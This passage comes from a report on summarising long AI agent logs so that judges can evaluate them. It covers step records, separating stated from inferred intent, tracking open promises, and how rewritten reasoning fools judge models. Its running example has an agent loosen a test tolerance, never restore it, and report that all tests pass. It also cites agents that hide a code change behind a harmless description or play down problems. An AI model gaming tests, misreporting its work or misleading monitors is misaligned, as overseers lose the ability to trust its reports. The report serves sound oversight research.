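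Their summaries of two runs at the same task were similar whether or not the outcomes matched, so they hardly separated successful runs from failed ones. This makes sense when the summariser is not allowed to judge correctness. A judge therefore also needs the test results themselves, which belong in the "Changed" or "Errors" field of the step that produced them.

The summaries improved the predictions. When Duan and colleagues stopped using them to choose which tasks to run, the average error in predicted scores rose from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Their system also gives less weight to incomplete or malformed summaries, which protected it when they deliberately blanked some. These experiments did not compare summaries written in fixed fields with summaries written in prose.

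*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works at a finer scale. It splits each turn into what the agent observed, thought and did. A model then picks out revealing passages in the thought and the action and labels each one using a scheme called ActOnomy. Each label includes the exact words it is based on. ActOnomy has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories.

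In one run, a coding agent failed to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. Four quotes from near the end show that the agent concluded its changes were in place, wrote that it would be prudent to test them, admitted that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted anyway. Gao and colleagues then looked at 32 runs by the same agent and found that it made a similar admission and then submitted in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. The numbers are small, but the example shows how quotes from single turns can lead an evaluator to a pattern worth checking.

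To test the labels, two of the researchers independently coded the same 20 sentences. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the sub-actions. It was 0.74 and 0.71 between a model and the main human coder. The same two people had reached only 0.53 and 0.48 in an earlier round, before the researchers clarified some ambiguous definitions.

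These figures look respectable, but they are based on sentences from research papers that describe agents. Agent logs are often harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues also ran checks on logs and concluded that the labels support comparisons of broad actions between agents, but that finer interpretation and diagnosis need further validation.

The quotes are more useful than the labels for judging a single run. The edit at step 143 would probably count as "executing", as would thousands of harmless edits. Labels are better for counting behaviour across many runs, and an evaluator can add them to the records later.

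### Recording errors and weak evidence

Code can fill in much of the "Errors" field, using pattern-matching rules like those in LiteTrajEval. But the absence of an error message doesn't prove that a step worked. For example, an agent may say it has fixed a bug without running any tests.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GENMEM*, deal with this problem in a system that gives agents a memory of earlier runs. A model summarises each run in nine fields:

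- the run's identifier, its evaluation and the agent's answer
- a numbered list of steps, and the steps that mattered most
- the evidence or calculation behind the answer
- signs of success, signs of failure, and notes on weak evidence

The summariser may not invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence. If a run contains only a final answer, the summariser must mark it as weak evidence rather than describe a procedure that nobody observed. Jiang and colleagues separate the outcome from the quality of the evidence, so a correct answer with no visible working can still count as poorly supported. An outcome can be a success, a failure or unverified, and in interactive tasks only a signal from the environment can establish success.

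A step record can use "not shown" in a similar way. Suppose an agent edits a function and writes that the bug is gone. The "Said" field contains the claim, the "Changed" field contains the edit, and the effect on the bug is "not shown" until a test result appears. The judge can then see that the claim is still unsupported.

Two of the GenMem fields would be risky in an evaluation. The failure field must list realistic remaining risks even when the run was correct. This may help a future agent, but a judge could mistake an imagined risk for something that happened. The field for the most important steps requires knowledge of the whole run. If a model summarises step 141 as it comes, the model has no information showing that the promise will matter a hundred steps later. Jiang and colleagues tested their system by removing whole components, so their results don't show how much any one field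 contributes.

### What to copy word for word

A summariser can paraphrase most explanations and nearly all routine output. It should copy the following exactly:

- numbers, file paths, identifiers and commands
- promises, plans and claims that work is finished
- error messages
- instructions and permissions from people

In all of these, a small change can alter the meaning. The missing minus sign in the OSWorld example reversed the direction of an edit. Summarising "I will restore it before finishing" as "the agent considered restoring it later" loses the commitment. If a person allowed the agent to run the tests, describing this as permission to "work with the tests" could make an edit that nobody approved look permitted.

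Code should do the copying where it can. Tool calls have a fixed structure, so software can copy the file name and the new value without a model. When a model selects a quote, software can check that the same words occur in the log entry and reject the record if they don't. Gao and colleagues use a guard against invented quotes when they extract sentences from papers. Checking for an exact match catches altered wording, but not relevantquotes the model omitted or quotes it took out of context.

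In those cases, the reader has to go back to the log, so the record needs a source pointer as well as a step number. The step number shows when something happened, while the pointer identifies the log entry and, if a tool printed thousands of lines, the relevant ones. Code should fill in both, since a model may miscopy long identifiers.

Asking a judge to cite its evidence may also improve its decisions slightly. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues required their judge to cite the facts it relied on, the success rate rose by about one point with each of two agents.

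### Replacing long outputs with placeholders

Some outputs are too long for the summariser to copy but too important to paraphrase. Software can save each of these outputs and replace it with a short name, such as OUTPUT-142, before the summariser reads the step. The summariser includes the name in the record, and software restores the original text, unaltered by any model, when the judge needs it.

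The summariser in an agent system called CyberEvolver replaces long outputs with placeholders. The drawback is that the summariser can't report anything in the text it hasn't read, such as a warning on line 3,000 of a test's output. Code should therefore scan the full output for errors first, and the placeholder should include the output's length and a few of its lines. The evaluator should restore outputs selectively, since restoring all of them would bring back most of the original log.

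CyberEvolver's summariser also drops the agent's raw actions. That can be reasonable if the reader only needs to know what the agent found out, but it is unsafe for an evaluator when the action itself is the evidence, such as deleting a file or sending a command to an off-limits machine. At step 143 of the tolerance run, the agent writes no text alongside its action, and the result may only confirm that the file was saved. Without the action, the record would not show that the tolerance had changed.

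Dropping actions is also unsafe when the agent's own description may be misleading. In the Hugging Face incident, a summary that left out the disguised code change would have kept only its harmless-looking description. Even opening a file can matter if the rules forbid it. The safest course is to keep the tool's name and target for every step, and to use placeholders only for long contents, such as the full text of a new file.

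### The tolerance run in 240 records

Here are the records for the two crucial steps, with an invented file name.

| Field | Step 141 | Step 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Said | "I'll loosen this test's tolerance for now and restore it before finishing." | None |
| Did | Checked the slow test that started at step 140 | Edited `tests/test_solver.py`: `atol=0.000001` became `atol=0.001` |
| Changed | None; the slow test was still running | The file now contains the new value |
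| Errors | None | None |
| Source | Entries 281–282 | Entries 285–286 |

The "None" under "Said" at step 143 is important. A summariser that has just read step 141 might write that the agent "temporarily loosened the tolerance, as planned". Nothing at step 143 shows that the change is temporary, and the phrase would make the edit look harmless to anyone who read only that record. The summariser may need the previous few steps to work out what "it" or "that file" refers to, but each record should contain only what happened in its own step. The judge should then connect the promise with the edit when reading the records together.

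The judge can also see from the record of step 143 which file to check for later edits, and code can list every record that mentions `tests/test_solver.py`. That list could omit a script that rewrites many files without naming them, so comparing the file at the start and end of the run is a better check if the evaluator has both copies.

At an average of 150 tokens per step, the records for the whole run come to 240 × 150 = 36,000 tokens, about one seventeenth of the log. They fit into a 200,000-token context window, so the judge can read the promise, the edit and the final report together. A person could read them in a little under two hours, compared with 30 hours for the full log.

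The summariser still has to read all 600,000 tokens once, so the records save little unless the evaluator has several questions. Reading the tolerance run twelve times, as METR did with each transcript in its investigation, would take 7.2 million tokens. Writing the records once and reading them twelve times would take about 1 million, not counting instructions and the judge's answers. This works only if the records contain what the evaluator is looking for. To check for something outside the six fields, such as a change in how politely the agent treats people, the evaluator would have to go back to the log.

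## Keeping the agent's stated reasons separate from the reader's guesses

A judge usually wants to know why an agent acted as well as what it did. A summariser can quote a reason or plan that the agent wrote down (stated intent) or work one out from the agent's actions (inferred intent). In a summary, the two can look alike. "The agent loosened the tolerance to get a failing test to pass" reads like a report of step 143 in the tolerance run, but nothing in the log supports that motive. The agent's message at step 141 contains a plan and a promise, but no reason for the change. The test may have been failing, or the agent may have wanted a rough version working first. A judge will probably see cheating if it takes the first guess as fact and excuse the edit if it takes the second.

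### Where agents write down what they intend

An evaluator who runs the agent can ask for its reasons along the way, but the reader of a finished log has only what the agent happened to write. Stated intent can appear in five places:

- **Reasoning text.** Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is often the fullest source, but developers may withhold it.
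- **The message before a tool call.** This is usually a sentence or two for the person watching.
- **Plan files and task lists.** Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, observe that agents on long tasks spell out their plans to stay coherent, either as an outline that they refine or as a checklist that they update. An agent can delete an item from its list, so the summariser needs the earlier versions as well as the last one.
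- **Description fields in tool calls.** Some tools let the agent describe a command beside the command itself. The description is only a claim about the action, as the disguised code change in the Hugging Face incident shows.
- **Instructions to sub-agents.** When an agent delegates work, it has to explain what it wants, so these instructions can contain goals that it never mentions to the user.

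The record should include each quote's source, because an agent may write different things for different readers. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge that a hint influenced their answer. In an exploratory analysis, it found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning text but left it out of their final answer.

### What developers let outside evaluators read

Evaluators outside the company that built a model often can't read its original reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation for its Claude models, says the API never returns the raw text, and at most returns a summary written by a different model. On most recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the summary is off by default, and the log contains an empty reasoning block with an encrypted copy that the evaluator can't read. Evaluators who want summaries therefore have to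 switch them on before the run starts.

Some Claude models also write progress updates, short notes before a tool call about what the agent has found and will do next. The evaluator receives a summary of these too, normally a sentence or two. The model can skip them, and it writes fewer in long chains of tool calls, where an evaluator would need them most. If the evaluator asks for full summaries, the updates look the same as summarised reasoning, so the summariser can't identify the text the agent wrote for a reader.

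Other developers have similar policies. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's hosted models don't offer the raw chain of thought, unlike its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can run. The company can return the hosted models' reasoning in encrypted form for use in later turns. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese documentation for its models, warns that a summary of the reasoning may be empty or missing.

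Some customers may be able to arrange access to a model's full reasoning instead of a summary. A January 2026 copy of AWS's *Extended thinking* tells customers who want this for Claude 4 models to contact their account team. It also warns that the instructions given to the summarising model may change. Two logs from the same agent could therefore differ because the developer changed its summariser between runs.

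In the tolerance run, if the agent made its promise in its reasoning text and the developer returned an empty block, the log would contain the edit but not the promise. If the developer returned a summary instead, the summary might have replaced "restore it before finishing" with "a temporary change". Even if the evaluator's summariser copied that phrase exactly, it would not be quoting the agent, so it should mark the phrase as the developer's summary.

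### Rules for the summariser

Five rules keep stated and inferred intent apart:

1. Quote the reason, with its step number and the place where the agent wrote it.
2. Record whether the agent wrote it before or after the act.
3. Label an inferred reason as inferred, and list the steps it rests on.
4. Write "none stated" if the agent gave no reason in the text available, and add "reasoning not shown" if the developer withheld the reasoning.
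5. Keep a list of open promises and pass it from chunk to chunk.

It matters when the agent gave a reason, because an agent that explains an edit afterwards already knows how it turned out. Suppose the agent in the tolerance run had written at step 240 that the old tolerance was unrealistic. This might be true, but it would differ from any reason the agent gave before the edit, and the judge should be able to see that.

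Inferred reasons can go in separate notes on the chunk, but not in the step records, where inferring unobserved reasoning is banned. For example, the note "Inferred: the edit at step 143 carries out the plan at step 141 (same test, two steps later)" is a safe inference. "Inferred: the agent never meant to restore the tolerance" is much weaker, because an agent that forgot its promise to do so could leave exactly the same log.

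*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such guesses are hard to settle. Observers can infer what an animal believes from its behaviour because they already have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, they are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two could explain the same actions. The paper considers actions that contradict an agent's assertions the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. The tolerance run contains no such contradiction, because "all tests pass" is true and the agent never claims that it restored the tolerance.

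A form that allows "not enough information" as an answer helps the summariser avoid guessing. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), people used such a form to annotate stories about blame. They marked each of five factors, including intention, obligation and the ability to prevent the outcome, as present, absent or impossible to determine, and were instructed not to infer motives that the text didn't support. For the failure to restore the tolerance, obligation is present because the agent promised to restore it. Ability is probably present too, since the agent had 97 more steps and had already edited the file once, but intention is impossible to determine.

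*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) describes a similar two-stage procedure for models. The model first proposes an intention that would explain the behaviour, then checks whether the evidence supports it. At the second stage, a summariser could check whether the steps it cites would fit a different motive equally well.

### Carrying open promises from chunk to chunk

A list of open promises avoids the losses that come from rewriting a running summary, as long as code stores the entries and the model can only add to them. Each entry contains the quote, its step number, what would fulfil the promise, and a status of open, kept or withdrawn. The model can propose a change of status, but it has to cite the step that justifies it. A later message saying "tolerance restored" is only another claim, so the model has to find the edit that restored the tolerance before it can propose marking the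 promise as kept.

Agents constantly announce small plans, such as "next I'll run the tests". To keep the list short, the summariser should add only promises that are still open at the end of the chunk. Phrases such as "for now", "temporarily" and "before finishing" can help identify these.

Here is the entry for the tolerance run, using the twelve chunks from the safe cuts described earlier.

| Chunk | Steps | What the list contains afterwards |
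|---|---|---|
| 7 | 121–142 | Step 141: "I'll loosen this test's tolerance for now and restore it before finishing." Fulfilled by: an edit that restores the old value. Status: open |
| 8 | 143–162 | Adds: step 143 changed `atol` from 0.000001 to 0.001 in `tests/test_solver.py`. Status: open |
| 9–11 | 163–222 | No change |
| 12 | 223–240 | Still open at the end; step 240 reports that all tests pass |

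The reader of chunk 12 now has the promise, in the agent's own words, next to the final report. A list of 30 promises at 40 tokens each would add 1,200 tokens per chunk, or at most 14,400 over the run, about 2% of the log.

The summariser may fail to recognise a promise and leave it off the list, and no later chunk can recover it. It may also close a promise too early, for example by mistaking an edit to a different tolerance for the promised restoration. Code can catch some of these errors by comparing the file's values at the start and end of the run.

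### Slipstream: checking the facts and the plan

A summary can keep all the relevant facts and still change what the agent is trying to do. Chen and colleagues give an example from compaction. A coding agent had to remove calls to a function from `a.py` but leave them in `b.py`. Compaction happened after the agent had finished with `a.py`. The summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, so the agent also changed `b.py` and broke the code.

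Other summaries leave out facts. In a web search for a first name, an agent had partly verified "Tom" and had two other candidates to check. The summary listed only those two, and the agent never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. Omissions accounted for roughly 90% of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues found.

Such errors are hard to catch during a run because nobody knows yet what the agent will need. Once the agent works from the summary, its later steps follow from the error and can look coherent. Slipstream avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with its full history while another model call writes the summary. Meanwhile, the agent takes an average of 2.1 more steps in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and 3.7 in SWE-bench Verified. Since it takes these steps without seeing the summary, they provide an independent test of the summary.

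A judge then compares the summary with those steps and gives two scores from 0 to 10. The plan score measures whether the steps pursue the items the summary lists as unfinished. The fact score measures whether the summary contains the facts the steps rely on. The system averages the scores and accepts the summary if the average is at least 7. Otherwise, it uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary. The agent then continues from the summary and the full text of the extra steps.

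Chen and colleagues compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction, which pauses the agent and accepts every summary. The ranges cover three settings for how much text triggers compaction.

| Agent and benchmark | Success with ordinary compaction | Success with Slipstream | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% | 6.4–8.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, SWE-bench Verified | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% | 2.6–6.6 |
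| Qwen3.5-9B, BrowseComp | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% | 2.7–4.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, BrowseComp | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% | 1.3–3.4 |

Slipstream also cut the average time per task by 11% to 40%, because the agent no longer waits for the summary. The accuracy gain seems to come from the checking and repair. When Chen and colleagues let the Qwen agent continue during compaction but accepted every summary unchecked, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified stayed close to that of ordinary compaction.

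The judge rejected 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries on SWE-bench Verified and 1.0% to 3.5% on BrowseComp. Compaction can happen several times in a run, so even a low rejection rate can affect many runs. A very small model can work as the judge. With Llama-3.2-3B in that role, the Qwen agent gained 4.8 to 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The results are good evidence that checking summaries helps small agents with small contexts. On SWE-bench Verified, compaction began at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The gains of one or two points could be due to chance. Averaging the two scores also looks like a mistake, because a summary that scores 10 for facts and 4 for the plan averages 7 and passes, although the two checks are meant to catch a summary that fails either one. An evaluator who borrows the method should set a minimum for each score.

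This method is easy to borrow because an evaluator already has the rest of the log. A judge can compare each chunk's summary with the first few steps of the next chunk. In the tolerance run, suppose the summary of chunk 7 leaves out the promise. Chunk 8 opens with the edit at step 143, which matches nothing the summary lists as unfinished, so the plan score should be low.

The method would fail one chunk later if the summary of chunk 8 dropped the promise. That summary would still fit the steps that follow, because the agent ignores the promise too. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of compaction errors on SWE-bench Verified surfaced within three steps, but that figure includes only errors that changed the agent's behaviour. Compaction has to preserve what the agent will use, while an evaluator also needs to know what the agent should have used and didn't. The evaluator should therefore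 check the list of open promises against the original text of each chunk as well as the steps that come after it.

### What a stated reason proves

An accurate quote proves that the agent wrote the words, but the words may not describe what drove its behaviour. Recent experiments have had mixed results on whether they do.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) studied agents playing poker. The agents had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in relative to the pot, the rule for choosing a move, and their decision. This let Wang check whether the decision followed from the reasoning and whether the agent carried it out.

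The agents nearly always did what they had decided. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But the decision often didn't follow from the reasoning. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to break even on a call. Under the rule it had just written down, it should have raised, but it only called, explaining that the hand was marginal. Haiku made 218 errors of this kind in 1,928 decisions, and all but one were too cautious. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% in a separate comparison. DeepSeek-Reasoner made such errors much less often.

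Wang also found that the apparent mismatch between decision and action rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite when software guessed the decision from phrases in the free text instead of reading it from a labelled line. A player may write "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and a crude search can pick the wrong option. A summariser should quote the final decision rather than infer it from the reasoning.

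These agents acted on their decisions immediately. A promise that takes a hundred steps to fulfil is a harder test, and even a firm commitment may be a poor guide to whether the agent will keep it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to following their rules and then put them under pressure to break them. A judge rated the stated commitment as strong or absolute in every run, but the agents still broke the rules in 6.2% of runs with GLM, 2.9% with Gemma and 5.5% with DeepSeek. Because the agents sounded committed in every run, an evaluator could not have used their statements to predict which runs would involve a broken rule.

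Code can detect some simple mismatches between words and actions. *CURA* (2026), an alarm system for computer-use agents, flags a step if the agent announces a new strategy but repeats one of its last three actions. It rounds click positions so that nearly identical clicks count as repeats. This check wouldn't catch the broken promise in the tolerance run, where the agent does nothing.

Hint experiments test whether a model admits to an influence that researchers planted. The results depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, a Claude Sonnet judge classed 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of text patterns and another model classed 82.6% that way. The gap was largest for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Evaluators should therefore be wary of any single percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is.

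"Faithful" can also mean different things. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested models trained to reason more briefly, measuring faithfulness by whether the reasoning helped predict the model's answers to related questions, and monitorability by whether the reasoning revealed that something had influenced the answer. The training mostly reduced faithfulness but mostly preserved monitorability. Some methods shortened the reasoning by 40% to 65% with no loss of faithfulness.

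*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that good results on one property shouldn't count as evidence for the other. A judge may miss a problem because the reasoning hides it or because the task is too hard for that judge to follow. Evaluators also can't assume that newer models will be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

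### Judging with and without the agent's reasons

Some evaluators respond to these problems by hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a judge to label what coding agents did. The researchers showed it only the tool calls and results, because a manual inspection had found that the reasoning misled it. With the reasoning hidden, 80.5% of the judge's labels were correct, and it found 75.0% of the behaviours that people had marked. The paper doesn't report the same scores with the reasoning included, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

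*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that stated reasons can make a judge too lenient. A model rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 web-agent runs, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one run, the agent was supposed to select March 30 but clicked March 31. The model rewrote the reasoning to claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

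The most effective rewrites included made-up progress. With these, GPT-4o judged failed runs successful 27.3 percentage points more often and reversed 41.8% of its correct failure verdicts. (The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" appears to be a relative increase.) Replacing the screenshots with written captions reduced the rise to 17.5 points, so poor reading of images explained only part of it. Making the agent sound more confident, without inventing anything, typically raised the rate by 5 to 10 points.

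These are artificial rewrites, and the judges are older models. Stronger judges such as o4-mini were less affected, but o4-mini's false passes still rose by up to 7.5 points. A separate experiment used two real agents, one told to report problems plainly and the other to play them down. They completed nearly the same share of 50 tasks, but the judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by about 20 points. METR found its analysis agents too credulous in much the same way.

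Keeping the agent's reasoning can help because actions alone can be ambiguous. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the original reasoning, most judges recognised fewer of the successful runs, with a drop of about 13 points for o4-mini. The paper suggests that the judges misread actions without the explanation. They might also invent motives for the agent, as in the guess about a failing test, but the experiment didn't measure this. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning had a similar drawback. It cut the rise in GPT-4o's false passes from 27 points to 18, but judges that were better at resisting the rewritten reasoning also tended to reject more genuine successes.

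*Divergent Paths* (2026) found the reasoning less useful, because it added almost nothing to a prediction based on the actions and results. The study trained a predictor to tell successful runs from failed ones, using one model's attempts at 37 customer-service tasks. The reasoning alone predicted the outcome well, scoring 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* depended on the reasoning more, possibly because a trained predictor can learn what the actions usually mean, while a general-purpose judge has to interpret them without that training.

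A judge deciding whether an agent completed its task can rely mainly on actions and results, and should give the agent's claims of success no weight without them. But the judge needs to see what the agent said to decide whether it broke a promise or misled someone. In the tolerance run, for example, a judge who didn't see step 141 would find an unexplained edit but no broken promise.

The step records for the tolerance run are short enough, at 36,000 tokens, for an evaluator to have the judge read them twice, once with the "Said" field hidden and once with it visible. If the verdict changes, a person should read the quotes that changed it. They may reveal a broken promise, which is a good reason for a harsher verdict, but a mere claim of success is a poor reason to be more lenient.

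## Asking the agent to state its plan during the run

An evaluator who runs the agent can ask it for short messages about its plan during the run, rather than depend on the reasons it happens to write down. These messages are ordinary output, so they appear in the log in full even when the developer withholds the agent's reasoning. They may not be truthful, but the judge knows where to find them and when the agent wrote them.

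Four questions cover most of what a judge needs:

1. What is your current goal?
2. Why are you taking this approach?
3. What have you changed since your last message?
4. What have you promised to do and not yet done?

The evaluator can ask the agent for its plan at fixed intervals, ask when a particular event occurs, or have the agent keep a written plan up to date. Agent developers already use all three designs, mainly to improve performance or show users what the agent is doing.

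### Messages at fixed intervals

Hugging Face's *Building good agents* explains that a developer using the agent framework smolagents can set the agent to plan at a chosen interval, such as every three steps. At each planning step, the agent updates a list of facts it knows and considers what to do next, without making a tool call. An evaluator would have to add the questions about reasons, changes and promises. Hugging Face's *Human-in-the-Loop* shows how to pause the run after the agent writes a plan, so that a person can review or change it. An evaluator could use the same pause to save the plan unchanged.

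Fixed intervals make a missing message easy to notice. Letting the agent decide when to write a message seems unreliable, though it would be simpler. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) found that models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or never.

They also tested how often an agent should plan, using Llama-3.3-70B in a survival game and a maze-like search task. Intermediate intervals gave the best results. In the search task, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most. *PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite with a smaller Llama model, whose success rate fell by 14.96% when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. But PilotRL had trained that model to plan at every step, so longer intervals put it at a disadvantage. Neither study shows how often an evaluator should ask for a plan, because both measured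 how well the agent performed its task, not how useful its plans were to a judge.

The main weakness of fixed intervals is that an agent can make a promise and break it between two messages.

### Messages triggered by events

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileUse*, describe a phone-operating agent with a module that reviews its last few actions when one of three things happens:

- the agent repeats an action
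- the same screenshot appears again
- errors in single actions accumulate

The module compares the recent actions with the user's instruction and a progress summary, then gives the agent feedback on whether it is on course. This feedback is therefore an outside assessment of the agent, not the agent's own statement of what it intends to do. An evaluator could keep the triggers but ask the agent itself the four questions.

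These triggers detect an agent that is stuck. The agent in the tolerance run is making steady progress, so none of them would fire. An evaluator looking for misconduct needs triggers based on the criteria, such as an edit to a test, a deleted file or a change in permissions. At step 143, the software could hold the edit to the test until the agent explained why it wanted the change, whether it was temporary, and when it would undo it. The judge would then have the agent's stated reason for the edit, which the original log lacks.

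MobileUse also reviews the whole run when the agent declares the task finished, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Asking the agent at that point which promises it hasn't yet kept might reveal that it never restored the tolerance from step 240, and would give it a last chance to do so.

Triggers can keep the number of messages low. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replans when its partner behaves unexpectedly. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned a similar reward. But a trigger that rarely fires is useful to an evaluator only if it fires at the right moments. It also can't catch a kind of fault that nobody thought to list, so a few messages at fixed intervals are still worth keeping.

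### A plan that the agent keeps current

Cloudera's *Task planning* describes a feature in which agents write a to-do list during the run and work through it in order, while the user watches their progress. The documentation gives no evidence on how the list affects the agent.

For an evaluation, each item in the agent's plan should state the goal, the reason for the approach and how to tell when the work is done. If the agent changes or drops an item, it should add a reason. If it promises to do something later, it should add that as an unfinished item. In the tolerance run, the agent would add "restore `atol` to 0.000001 in `tests/test_solver.py`" at step 141, and the item would still be open at step 240. The evaluator should save every version of the plan.

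*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that divide this work between two roles. A planner sets one subgoal at a time, explains which observed facts make it feasible, and describes how to tell when it is complete. An actor chooses the actions and reports whether to continue, discuss a problem or move on. Each new subgoal replaces the last, so every action falls under exactly one subgoal.

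The paper states this rule explicitly in a separate method for turning finished runs into training data. GPT-5.6 Sol divides a run into consecutive subgoals that cover every action exactly once, including mistakes and loops, and marks the actions that depart from their subgoal. It identifies the subgoals after the run, so they are not the agent's own stated intent. The rule is still useful for an evaluator because every action must be assigned to a subgoal. If the agent's subgoal at step 143 were "speed up the solver", an edit to a test's tolerance would stand out.

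An abandoned plan is weak evidence of misconduct, because agents often revise their plans. According to a judging model, Paglieri and colleagues' best trained agent completed 20% of its plans and appropriately dropped 41%. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more subgoals after revising their plans, but when the plans were in ordinary prose, they became over-elaborate and the share of steps that matched a human plan fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. With plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, the share stayed at about 85%, although more of the necessary steps were missing. A fixed format may therefore make versions of a plan easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan is complete.

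Following a plan also doesn't prove that the agent understood its situation. Li and colleagues asked the planner and the actor separately for basic facts about the same view of a grid puzzle, such as how many boxes it contained. Among runs in which the actor followed every subgoal, 82.9% contained at least one disagreement about those facts. A judge that only checks actions against the plan would miss these disagreements. Their full method, which shows the planner and actor where they disagree and lets them discuss it, raised success on one set of puzzles from 38.6% to 54.4%. This is good evidence that comparing reports helps agents work together, but it doesn't show that the reports help a judge reach a correct verdict. The MobileUse experiments don't test this either.

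### The tolerance run with five messages

Suppose the evaluator asks the four questions at steps 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200. At 300 tokens each, the answers add 1,500 tokens of output, or 0.25% of the log. The first three messages come before the promise. The one at step 160 should look something like this:

| Question | Answer at step 160 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the remaining modules to pass their tests |
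| Reason for the approach | Finishing the other modules first will show whether the solver needs more work |
| Changes since step 120 | Loosened `atol` in `tests/test_solver.py` from 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Open promises | Restore that tolerance before finishing (step 141) |

If the agent writes this and still never restores the tolerance, the judge has stronger evidence than before. The agent remembered the promise 17 steps after the edit, and again at step 200 if it repeated the item there. It could have forgotten in the last 40 steps, but its final report that all tests pass would look more misleading.

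The agent might instead leave the tolerance out of its answer, accidentally or deliberately. A judge that read only the five messages would then miss the fault, so the messages should supplement the step records rather than replace them. With both, the judge can compare the answer at step 160 with the record of step 141 and see what is missing.

The agent might also list the promise and then keep it. That would be better for the code, but the run would no longer show what the agent does when nobody asks it to state its plan.

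### The message may change the agent's behaviour

Asking the agent about promises it hasn't yet kept reminds it that it has some. The message also stays in the agent's context, where it may influence later steps or survive a compaction that would otherwise have removed the promise.

MobileUse shows how much feedback during a run can change an agent's results. Of 116 phone tasks, the agent failed 59 without the reviewing modules. With them, it succeeded at 18 of those 59 but failed 4 of the 57 it had completed without them. Some of these changes may be due to ordinary variation between runs. The modules also point out errors, which is a much stronger intervention than asking neutral questions.

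*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* comes closer to testing the questions alone. In one comparison, the planner and actor wrote their factual reports, but no disagreements were sent back. The table gives success rates on two sets of grid puzzles.

| Models | Sokoban, no reports | Sokoban, reports | MiniGrid, no reports | MiniGrid, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles | 79.4% | 82.8% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
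| GPT-5.6 Terra in both roles | 67.0% | 65.5% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Sol plans, Terra acts | 75.1% | 76.1% | 38.6% | 39.4% |

The changes range from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 4.6. Some of this is probably noise, since another set of Sol runs that also collected reports without correcting anything scored 85.0% and 53.1%. Reports about visible facts therefore seem to have a small effect on success. Asking the agent about its promises could have a larger effect on whether it keeps them, because the question is directly about that behaviour.

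An evaluator can avoid the reminder by asking a copy of the agent. At step 160, the software sends the agent's current context and the four questions to the same model, saves the answer, and continues the original run without adding the questions or the answer to the agent's context.

Questioning copies of the agent has drawbacks. Five copies of the tolerance run would reread 1.5 million tokens in total if no compaction had occurred. A copy can report promises already in the log, but any new promise it makes doesn't bind the original agent. Its answer may also vary between attempts. When Li and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Opus 5, as the planner, to report on the same screenshot, 25.8% of pairs of reports disagreed. With a text description of the same scene, the figure fell to 4.8%. If a verdict depends on a copy's answer, the evaluator should ask more than once.

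### The agent may tidy up its story

With 40 steps between messages, the agent can describe a series of accidents and changes of mind as though it had planned them. The training-data method in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* shows how easily a model can do this. GPT-5.6 Sol takes a finished run and invents new reasons for the recorded actions without changing the actions themselves. It gives each stretch of the run a subgoal and writes the conversation that a planner and an actor might have had, including misunderstandings to account for the mistakes.

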